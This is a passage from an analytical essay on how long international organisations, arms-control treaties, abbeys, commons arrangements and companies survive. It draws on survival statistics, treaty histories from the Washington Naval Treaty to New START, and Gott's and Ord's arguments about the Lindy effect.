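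The effect of staff size on survival may be smaller than it looks. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the organisations, and most of those without them had ended. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if the historical literature gave no sign of a large staff, so they may have misclassified some large organisations that had ended. Governments also give more staff to organisations they want to keep, so government support may explain part of the effect.

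Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of flexible rules on death or replacement, whether the flexibility came from clauses that let members withdraw or amend the treaty or from loosely worded mandates. For national constitutions, by contrast, ease of amendment had the largest estimated effect. One reason could be that about three-quarters of the treaties have withdrawal and amendment clauses, which leaves few without them for comparison. Majority voting was associated with a higher risk of death in the first ten years or so and a lower risk later.

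They also found no significant effect of armed conflict between members, which seems to contradict Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. But most of their models start in 1945 and so leave out both world wars, and 36 deaths of organisations are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Dijkstra and Debre found that 10% of major organisations (those with a large membership, strong powers or a substantial staff) had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. Size seems to protect an organisation from ordinary trouble but not from the largest shocks. Four organisations with large secretariats died. The League of Nations died because of the Second World War, the commission governing the occupied Rhineland because of German rearmament, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, because the Cold War ended. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, lost out to UNESCO in a fast-changing field.

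### What happens to the work

Whether an organisation's end is dangerous depends on what happens to its work. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) traced this for 26 major organisations that had ended in *Governance abhors a vacuum*. They scored each from 0 to 3 for legal and institutional continuity, with one point if another body took over its functions for most of the same members, one if its structure carried over, and one if the legal documents linked the two. They also scored asset transfers from 0 to 3, with one point each for some property, a substantial share of the staff, and a full automatic transfer.

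Other bodies fully replaced or absorbed nine of the 26 organisations. The World Trade Organization, for example, took over everything from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Parts of another twelve survived, and five left nothing behind, including Comecon and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Full replacement was most common where the membership stayed much the same. Where the leading states changed, the new organisation often distanced itself from the old one and took only the assets it wanted. The European Union took over the functions of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, along with two of its agencies, but only three of its secretariat officials.

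Dijkstra and colleagues fairly conclude that cooperation is more resilient than the death rates suggest, but a partial afterlife can involve a long gap or a big loss of capacity. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, which collected farming statistics for governments, went dormant in 1939. Planning for its successor, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), began in Washington in 1943, and the FAO got its constitution in 1945. It inherited the institute's library and archives but not its staff. The case counts as one of the 21 afterlives, despite a gap of about six years.

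The International Refugee Organization shows that a handover can fail even when the successor starts work before the old organisation closes. In 1949 it had nearly 2,900 international officials and ran camps and ships for displaced people. When it closed in 1952, its successor, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, had a budget of $300,000, compared with more than $150 million for the old organisation's operations. The new office had only 99 officials in 1953. It later grew into a large operational agency because there were still refugees to help.

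The earlier example of a chain of institutions assumed that nine in ten handovers would be smooth, which gave a 61% chance of a thousand years of unbroken protection. Nine of these 26 cases were full replacements. If only those count as smooth handovers, the chance falls to about 4%. If every partial replacement counts too, it is 38%, but the agriculture and refugee cases show that counting them all is too generous.

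### From the League of Nations to the United Nations

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, is the most relevant case for existential risk because its main task was to prevent another world war. Formally, it overlapped with its replacement, the United Nations, for about six months. The UN Charter came into force on 24 October 1945, and the League dissolved itself on 19 April 1946.

In practice, the League had stopped working as a security organisation years before. Its last political act was to expel the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, and its Assembly did not meet again until it met to dissolve the League. The UN Security Council first met in January 1946. Collective security therefore lapsed for about six years, or nearly ten counting from 1936, when the League dropped its sanctions against Italy over the conquest of Ethiopia.

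Even on the shorter count, the world had no working security organisation for nearly a quarter of the 26 years from 1920. Under the earlier model of gaps, only about 1% would be tolerable. The gap also covered most of the Second World War and the development and first use of nuclear weapons.

The League's technical work fared better. Many officials left Geneva during the war for Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington, where they helped design the postwar institutions. About 200 joined the UN, which took over the League's headquarters, the Palais des Nations. But the UN Charter doesn't mention the League. The United States had never joined the League and the Soviet Union had been expelled, so neither wanted the UN to be its legal heir. As a result, according to Dijkstra and colleagues, one of the main datasets lists the League as replaced and another as dead.

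### When members leave

The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it ended. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied withdrawals from 1815 to 2014. About one in six was followed by the organisation's death, but a single withdrawal did not significantly change the risk of that happening. A state that leaves usually disagrees with the other members, so those that remain may find it easier to cooperate.

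An international organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. Each departure makes the organisation more expensive and less useful for the remaining members, which gives them a reason to leave too. (An arms treaty with only two parties ends when either one leaves.) But members may also leave because an organisation is already failing, so withdrawals may be partly a symptom of its decline.

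More surprisingly, organisations tended to survive when the most powerful state in a region left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that the other members often respond with reforms, and that the powerful state often comes back. Another possible explanation is that powerful states are more willing to leave organisations they expect to survive.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, fits this pattern. The United States left in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. In July 2025 it announced a third exit, which takes effect at the end of December 2026. By then UNESCO had found other sources of money, and the American share of its budget had fallen to about 8%.

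The United States, the World Health Organization's largest government donor, gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later. Argentina announced that it would leave too. In May 2025 the remaining members raised their fees by 20% and adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, but they also cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Losing two of its 194 members is therefore unlikely to end the organisation, though it can do less.

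In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN's framework convention on climate change. We have little historical evidence of what such a broad withdrawal will do, because the study of withdrawals ends in 2014 and mostly covers states that left one organisation at a time.

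## The record of arms-control treaties

Arms-control treaties are agreements between states to limit or ban particular weapons. Those that cover nuclear or biological weapons are the closest thing we have to institutions that keep existential risk low. Statistics on international organisations leave out many arms-control treaties because they have no organisation of their own. The table lists thirteen of the best-known treaties.

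| Treaty | In force | Parties | Verification | Status and cause of any ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush–Bagot (warships on the Great Lakes) | 1817– | United States and Britain, now Canada | None | In force |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 5 | None beyond exchanges of data on ships | Japan gave notice |
| Antarctic Treaty (no military bases or nuclear tests) | 1961– | More than 50 | Inspection of any station at any time | In force |
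| Outer Space Treaty (no nuclear weapons in orbit) | 1967– | More than 110 | Almost none in orbit | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970– | About 190 | Inspections of civilian nuclear sites | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | United States and Soviet Union, then Russia | Satellites | United States left to build missile defences |
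| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | Nearly 190 | None | In force; Soviet Union broke it secretly |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | United States and Soviet Union, then Russia | On-site inspections until 2001, and satellites | United States left over a Russian missile |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | 1992– | 30 | On-site inspections | Russia left in 2023; NATO members suspended it |
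| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | 193 | Inspections by a permanent organisation | In force; Syria broke it |
| Mine-ban convention | 1999– | 162 | Members' own reports | In force; five members left in 2025–26 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 2002– | 34 at its peak | The flights themselves | In force without the United States and Russia |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2011–2026 | United States and Russia | On-site inspections until 2020 | Fixed term ran out |

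Four of the thirteen treaties have ended outright in about 640 treaty-years of observation, a hazard of 0.6% a year. That is close to the figure for premodern states, but Rush–Bagot accounts for a third of those years. The rate also counts CFE and Open Skies as surviving, although neither restrains Russia any more.

The Washington, ABM, INF, CFE, Open Skies and New START treaties all limited or monitored the forces of rival powers in the past century or so. If we count CFE and Open Skies as ending when Russia left, the six lasted 23 years on average, which is a hazard of about 4% a year. This estimate is unreliable, because adding just one more treaty between rivals, Rush–Bagot, cuts it to 1.7%. Apart from Rush–Bagot, no treaty in the table has been in force for 70 years, so there is almost no direct evidence about how arms control fares over centuries.

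### The legal ways out

Most modern treaties let their members leave. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 3.5% of all ratifications. Withdrawal is therefore unusual, but these treaties cover many subjects, including postage and fisheries, and most never required governments to give up weapons.

The ABM, INF, NPT and New START treaties have almost the same exit clause. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the party judges this for itself, in practice the clause mainly requires it to give a reason and wait. The wait was six months under the ABM and INF treaties and is three months under the NPT.

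A notice period occasionally gives a government time to change its mind. In November 1864, after Confederate agents had raided Vermont from Canada, the United States gave notice that it would end the Rush–Bagot agreement, but it took the notice back the following March. In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. But in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only the one remaining day of the notice period had to pass, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

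The Antarctic Treaty is much harder to leave. A member can withdraw only if a review conference approves an amendment that then fails to enter into force within two years, and the member must then wait another two years. Nobody has called such a conference.

Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018), describes a dilemma that helps explain why governments don't make every treaty this hard to leave. States that fear cheating want strict, legally binding agreements, but a strict agreement might also trap them. An exit clause or a fixed term can get a cautious government to sign when it would otherwise refuse. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, and argues that governments tend to choose limited terms when they are unsure how the benefits of an agreement will turn out.

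This makes it hard to learn which designs last. If governments choose short terms and easy exits for the agreements they trust least, those agreements will end sooner whatever their design. Data are also scarce. Kreps's dataset covers all arms-control agreements proposed since 1945, but its dates are for signature and entry into force, so it is better suited to studying how treaties begin than how they end. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021) examined whether dispute bodies, verification, nuclear-armed members and technology transfer help agreements last longer, and described treaty design as a "rather unexplored area of arms control". For now, the histories of individual treaties are more informative.

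### The naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of their largest warships and build almost no new ones for ten years. The treaty fixed the total tonnage of these ships in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy.

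The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller warships, so countries competed to build those instead. A conference in 1927 ended without agreement on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set one for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy refused to accept it.

Many Japanese naval officers found the lower ratio humiliating, and the London treaty made their opposition much fiercer. In November 1930, a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through. Hamaguchi died the next year. Naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. By 1934, opponents of the treaties dominated the navy, and Japan was demanding the right to a fleet as large as any other country's.

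The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any of its five members could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. The others used the two years to negotiate, but Japan walked out of the talks in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not their number, and let members exceed the size limits if a country outside the treaty did. In 1937 Japan began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, compared with the old limit of 35,000. In 1938 the three remaining countries raised their limit to 45,000 tons.

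The limits had arguably suited Japan, because the United States could far outbuild it in an unrestricted race, as it did after 1940. A treaty that serves a country's interests can therefore still fail if people who see those interests differently come to power.

### The ABM and INF treaties

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that neither superpower would need to keep building more missiles if neither could shoot down the other's. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and an amendment in 1974 cut this to one site.

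The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, and it stayed in force through serious disputes. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. During the same period, the Reagan administration was planning missile defences in space and argued that the treaty allowed it to test them.

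By 2001, the Soviet Union was gone, interceptors had improved, and American officials worried more about missiles from countries such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that December, and the treaty ended six months later. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In 2018, he presented several new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and said Russia had developed them in response to the withdrawal. The harm from losing a treaty may therefore take many years to appear.

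The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each inspected the other's compliance. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too. Those launchers were part of the missile-defence system the United States had built since leaving the ABM Treaty. Verification by satellites and other intelligence did detect the Russian missile, but five years of complaints did not persuade Russia to give it up.

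China, which had never joined the treaty, had also become a problem for it. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific said about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile the treaty would have banned.

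A change in who the rivals were did even more damage to the CFE treaty. It gave Europe's two military blocs the same ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft. One bloc, the Warsaw Pact, had dissolved by the time the treaty entered into force in 1992, and many of its members later joined NATO. Governments signed a revised version in 1999, but NATO members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, though the treaty had no clause allowing that, and left in 2023.

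None of these treaties has a successor. For missile defence, the gap is now 24 years long.

### The NPT becomes permanent

The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any. The American and Soviet drafts of the 1960s would have made the treaty permanent from the start. Countries including West Germany and Italy objected to giving up nuclear weapons for ever under an untried agreement. As a compromise, the treaty would run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for a series of fixed periods.

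The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension, while several non-aligned countries preferred fixed periods, because the prospect of another renewal would put pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. An extension required a majority of all the treaty's members, and supporters of an indefinite one had collected more than 100 signatures, which was enough. But a divided vote could have left a large minority resenting the result, so the conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, put together a package that combined the indefinite extension with stronger review conferences every five years and a list of disarmament goals. The conference also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The members accepted all of this without a vote.

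Since the treaty had authorised the choice in advance, no parliament had to ratify the decision. The process is an unusually good example of how to make an institution permanent. Governments could try the arrangement for a generation before committing to it, and the default at the end was some form of extension.

When the non-nuclear countries agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they gave up most of their leverage in return for promises that the nuclear powers have only partly kept. Governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the proposed nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East doesn't exist. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has no scheduled end, but any member can still leave with three months' notice.

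### When nobody much wants the weapon

Several of the oldest treaties in the table may have survived because they required countries to give up little. Rush–Bagot allows each side only four small warships on the lakes, each with a single cannon, but relations between the United States and Britain improved so much in the nineteenth century that neither had a reason to build more. The two countries, and later Canada, reinterpreted the terms whenever they became inconvenient, for example to allow training ships. The Antarctic Treaty covers a continent with few military uses. When President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, his advisers thought these weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal the country already had.

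We can't infer from such cases that a treaty would restrain a government that badly wanted the weapon, or that it would hold if the weapon became attractive again. The Outer Space Treaty faced few serious challenges for more than half a century. In 2024, the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this and vetoed a United Nations resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

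### A treaty broken in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for 51 years. For the first 17, the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though it was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents.

In 1973, the year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Biopreparat hid much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, because the convention provides for no routine inspections. Western governments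 learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. The United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

A treaty can last a long time partly because verification is poor, but a survival analysis would still count all of those years as a success. The INF Treaty ended after one side detected a single type of banned missile, while the Biological Weapons Convention survived a far larger violation that other governments could only suspect. The United States also had more to gain by leaving the INF Treaty, which let it build missiles that it wanted. Leaving the biological convention would have gained it little and would have weakened a rule that also applied to everyone else.

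Biological weapons are especially hard to police because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, whereas the Krasnoyarsk radar was a huge building that a satellite could photograph. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access inspectors need to confirm that a country is complying can also reveal its military weaknesses to an enemy.

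### Where things stand in December 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. When those six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described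 Washington as holding out for a better agreement that included China. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms-control treaties, calls this "useful but woefully insufficient". It points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, and that no negotiations are under way.

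A similar gap occurred after START I, an earlier treaty on long-range weapons, expired in December 2009. New START entered into force 14 months later, but the two governments were already negotiating it when START I expired, and they signed it four months later. The present gap has lasted ten months, and the governments have no draft treaty to discuss.

The NPT is in better legal shape, but its members have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row, the latest of which ended on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the deadlock largely to one sentence in the draft, which said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international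 inspection. In 2022 the obstacle was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 it was the Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction that had been promised in 1995.

The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The treaty remains in force, and its members still say they support it. A final document needs consensus, so one or two angry governments can block it. Repeated failure is a warning sign, but it would be more worrying if members were leaving.

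#### Exits from the mine ban

The mine-ban convention bans anti-personnel mines completely, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million of them (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026, all because they feared Russia, which never joined. The convention still has 162 members (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026), so destroying a stockpile does not protect anyone for long if a country can easily replace it.

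A country at war can't lawfully leave the convention, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending it instead. The other members replied that the convention does not allow suspension, but the annual Landmine Monitor report found that Ukraine has been using mines. The wartime rule formally kept Ukraine in the convention without changing what its army did. It may also have hastened the five departures, since a country that expects to be attacked has to leave before the war starts.

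#### Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments are also trying to regulate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit its members to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating such rules, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

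The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Supporters of a mine ban faced the same obstacle there in the 1990s. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, and 122 countries signed a complete ban 14 months later. A similar group could probably write a treaty on autonomous weapons well before 2028. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban, and Russia's neighbours later left it because they feared Russia's army, which the treaty did not bind.

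## Institutions that have lasted a thousand years

A few institutions have outlasted nearly every state, constitution and treaty on record. The best known are probably the papacy and the Japanese imperial house, but some monasteries, universities and farmers' associations are also very old.

We know about these cases because they survived, and we can't tell from survivors alone whether the institutions that failed had the same features. This problem is called survivorship bias. Some institutions would also last this long by luck. If each had a 0.5% chance of ending every year, about the rate for premodern states, roughly seven in a thousand would last a millennium. The survivors show that an institution can last that long, but we need data on the failures to estimate how likely it is.

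### Popes, emperors and universities

The papacy is the office of the bishop of Rome, who leads the Catholic Church. Catholics count Saint Peter as the first pope, and historians generally think Rome had a single bishop by the late second century. The office has lasted, but the way of choosing popes has changed. The clergy and people of Rome chose the early ones, often under pressure from emperors or noble families, and a decree of 1059 gave cardinals the main role. From 1378 to 1417, two and later three men claimed to be pope at the same time. Popes also ruled much of central Italy for over a thousand years, until Italian troops took Rome in 1870. They kept their authority over Catholics after that, but the only territory they now govern is Vatican City.

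Japan's official list of emperors starts in 660 BC, but historians regard the early names as legendary and trace the line reliably from about the sixth century. The family has kept the throne since then, but for most of that time other people governed. Regents from the Fujiwara family dominated the court from the ninth century, and military rulers called shoguns held power for most of the period from 1192 to 1868. Shoguns wanted the emperor to appoint them, so they had a reason to keep him in place. Under the constitution of 1947, the emperor is a symbol of the state and has no political power.

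The oldest European universities, such as Bologna and Oxford, go back about 900 years. They have kept their names, their degrees and much of their self-government, while nearly everything they teach has changed. They have never had much power over outsiders, and they depend on governments to tolerate them. Revolutionary France abolished all of its universities in 1793. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognisable form, and 70 of them were universities. His list does not count the institutions that disappeared.

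### Benedictine abbeys

Benedictine monks follow a rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in the sixth century, and each abbey governs itself. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 abbeys for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, including those that failed. By 2008 these had lasted 604 years on average. The average fell to 463 years, across 150 foundations, when the researchers ignored the years before 1000, left out temporary closures, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two.

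Of the 150 abbeys, 125 had closed. Dividing closures by total years gives a hazard of about 0.18% a year, or an expected life of about 555 years. That is roughly a third of the hazard of premodern states. At that rate, one abbey in six would last a millennium. The true hazard was probably a little higher, because the adjusted figures omit 14 early abbeys that did not last much beyond the year 1000.

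Many of the abbeys closed at the same time, as happened with international organisations. Of the roughly seventy abbeys open in 1800, nearly fifty closed in 1802 and 1803, when German governments seized church property. An abbey's chance of surviving those two years had little to do with its age or how well its monks ran it.

Rost and colleagues attribute 79 of the closures to outside forces such as the Reformation and these seizures, and 40 to internal problems, including mismanagement, takeovers and conversion into collegiate churches, whose members could own property. They argue that good governance kept the number of internal failures low. Monks elect their abbot and vote on important business, candidates spend more than four years in the abbey before becoming full members, and monks from other abbeys carry out inspections.

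This is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of monasteries with different rules. The team also says internal problems affected only about a quarter of the abbeys, but those problems account for almost a third of the abbeys that closed. Some of the outside attacks may have had internal causes too, since the team acknowledges that the abbeys' wealth could have turned politicians against them.

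The Benedictine rule has lasted better than the abbeys. The post of cellarer, the monk who manages an abbey's finances, dates from the sixth century, according to *What can the corporate world learn from the cellarer?* Because many other abbeys followed the same rule, monks could revive a closed one, as they did in 1922 at Weingarten, 120 years after it closed. Having many institutions follow a set of rules seems to be a good way to preserve it, but any one institution may still close for a long time.

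### Villages that share land and water

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage a shared resource, such as a pasture, without overusing it. One was Törbel, a Swiss village that has had written rules for its common land since 1483. A rule from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. She also studied the plain around Valencia, Spain, where farmers have shared irrigation canals for centuries. Elected farmers still judge water disputes on Thursdays outside the city's cathedral. The canals and some of the customs probably date from the period of Muslim rule, which ended in 1238. Both arrangements have adapted to new governments and new kinds of farming, but neither has power over anyone except local users.

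In 1990, Ostrom proposed eight design principles that long-lived arrangements of this kind tend to share:

1. The resource and the group of people entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors who answer to the users check on the resource and on people's behaviour.
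5. Punishments start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. The government lets users organise themselves.
8. In large systems, small groups operate within larger ones.

Later reviews mostly support Ostrom's design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases from them. It split three of the principles in two, making eleven, and at least twice as many cases supported each principle as didn't. Most of the criticism came from theoretical papers.

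*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) recoded 69 of these cases with a stricter definition of success, which required a healthy resource and no serious conflict among users. Successful cases had 8.7 of the eleven principles on average, and failures had 4.3. The paper says that every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded, but its breakdown gives success rates of 86% for irrigation and 83% for forestry. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, so the exact figures are uncertain.

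Both reviews measure whether a community manages its resource well, not whether its institutions will last for centuries. Some of the principles would also be hard to apply to existential risk. For example, a small fine is a sensible response to a farmer who takes too much water for the first time, but it would be no use against someone who had just released an engineered pandemic pathogen.

### What company data add

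Companies that survive for centuries can give a misleading picture of how long companies usually last. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm founded in AD 578, stayed in business for more than 1,400 years before it went into liquidation in 2006. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 firms listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group of firms disappeared within ten years, and a firm's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. The team counted a firm as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy or liquidation only about 8%. Much of the firms' work therefore presumably continued under another name.

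At a constant hazard of 10% a year, about 1 firm in 22,000 would last a century, and even among 100 million companies, none would be likely to reach 200 years. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are hundreds of years old, a conflict that Daepp and colleagues acknowledge. One likely reason is that many very old firms are family businesses that never joined a stock market, so outsiders can't easily buy them. Some listed firms may also be unusually durable. The curve that best fits the full data levels off with about 7.5% of firms still alive, which suggests that more firms last a very long time than a constant hazard would allow. The survival rate of typical listed firms is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of the oldest companies, and vice versa.

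### Whether old things last longer

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to keep lasting longer. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where people speculated about comedians' careers. In one precise version, the median remaining life of something equals its age, so a book that has been in print for 40 years has an even chance of staying in print for another 40. This requires a hazard that falls as 1/t, where t is the age.

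Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect can arise even if nothing gets sturdier with age. Suppose an institution has a constant but unknown hazard, and we consider every value from zero to some maximum equally likely. Each year it survives is evidence against the higher values. After a long time t, our estimate of its hazard is about 1/t, though its true hazard hasn't changed. This is the same sorting as in the earlier mixture of flimsy and sturdy institutions.

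The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in another way. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he had no reason to think he had come at a special point in its history. He reasoned that he had a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life, in which case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, and he published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

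In general, if something is t years old, it will last at least s more years only if we are seeing it in the first t/(t + s) of its life. If every moment of its life is equally likely to be the one at which we see it, the chance is

P = t/(t + s).

The papacy is about 1,700 years old, counting from 313, when the Roman emperor Constantine legalised Christianity. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be 1,700/11,700, or about 15%. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, so its chance would be 56/10,056, or about 0.6%.

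These estimates depend almost entirely on how fast the hazard falls. The table compares three patterns that all give a hazard of 0.5% a year at age 200. The middle pattern uses a formula from Caves (2000), *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*.

| How the hazard changes with age | Chance of 10,000 more years at age 56 | At age 1,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves when the age doubles (Gott's rule) | 0.6% | 15% |
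| Halves when the age quadruples | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Stays constant | Less than 1 in a billion trillion | The same |

Gott's rule is wrong if the hazard is constant and we know its value. Most of the earlier models of premodern states roughly meet both conditions, at least after the first two centuries.

Caves, a physicist, argues that Gott's rule works only if we know of no typical lifespan for the thing in question. Otherwise we should start with what we know about such lifespans and rule out those shorter than the present age. He gives the example of a woman on her 50th birthday, who by the rule would have a one-in-three chance of living past 150. He says human institutions also have natural timescales, because their managers and supporters change with each generation.

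Gott tested his rule by predicting how much longer 313 world leaders in power in 1993 would stay in office. His ranges were meant to be right 95% of the time, and about 94% of them were. But they ran from 1/39 of a leader's time in office so far to 39 times that, so they were hard to get wrong. Caves proposed a harder test. He listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. He gave Gott odds of two to one, although the rule implied an even chance.

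Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the rule should work for the dogs as a group but not for the youngest or oldest alone, which are "special by definition". The same is true of the papacy if we choose it because it is old, so by Gott's standard we shouldn't use the 15% figure. He was less strict when a newspaper asked him about famous things, and he applied the rule to Stonehenge, Christianity and Oxford University, some of which are famous partly for their age.

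The Lindy effect also fades if the hazard can't fall below some minimum, as Ord points out. If wars, revolutions and other disasters give every institution at least a 0.1% chance of ending each year, even the oldest has at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

### Whether any of them suppressed a technology

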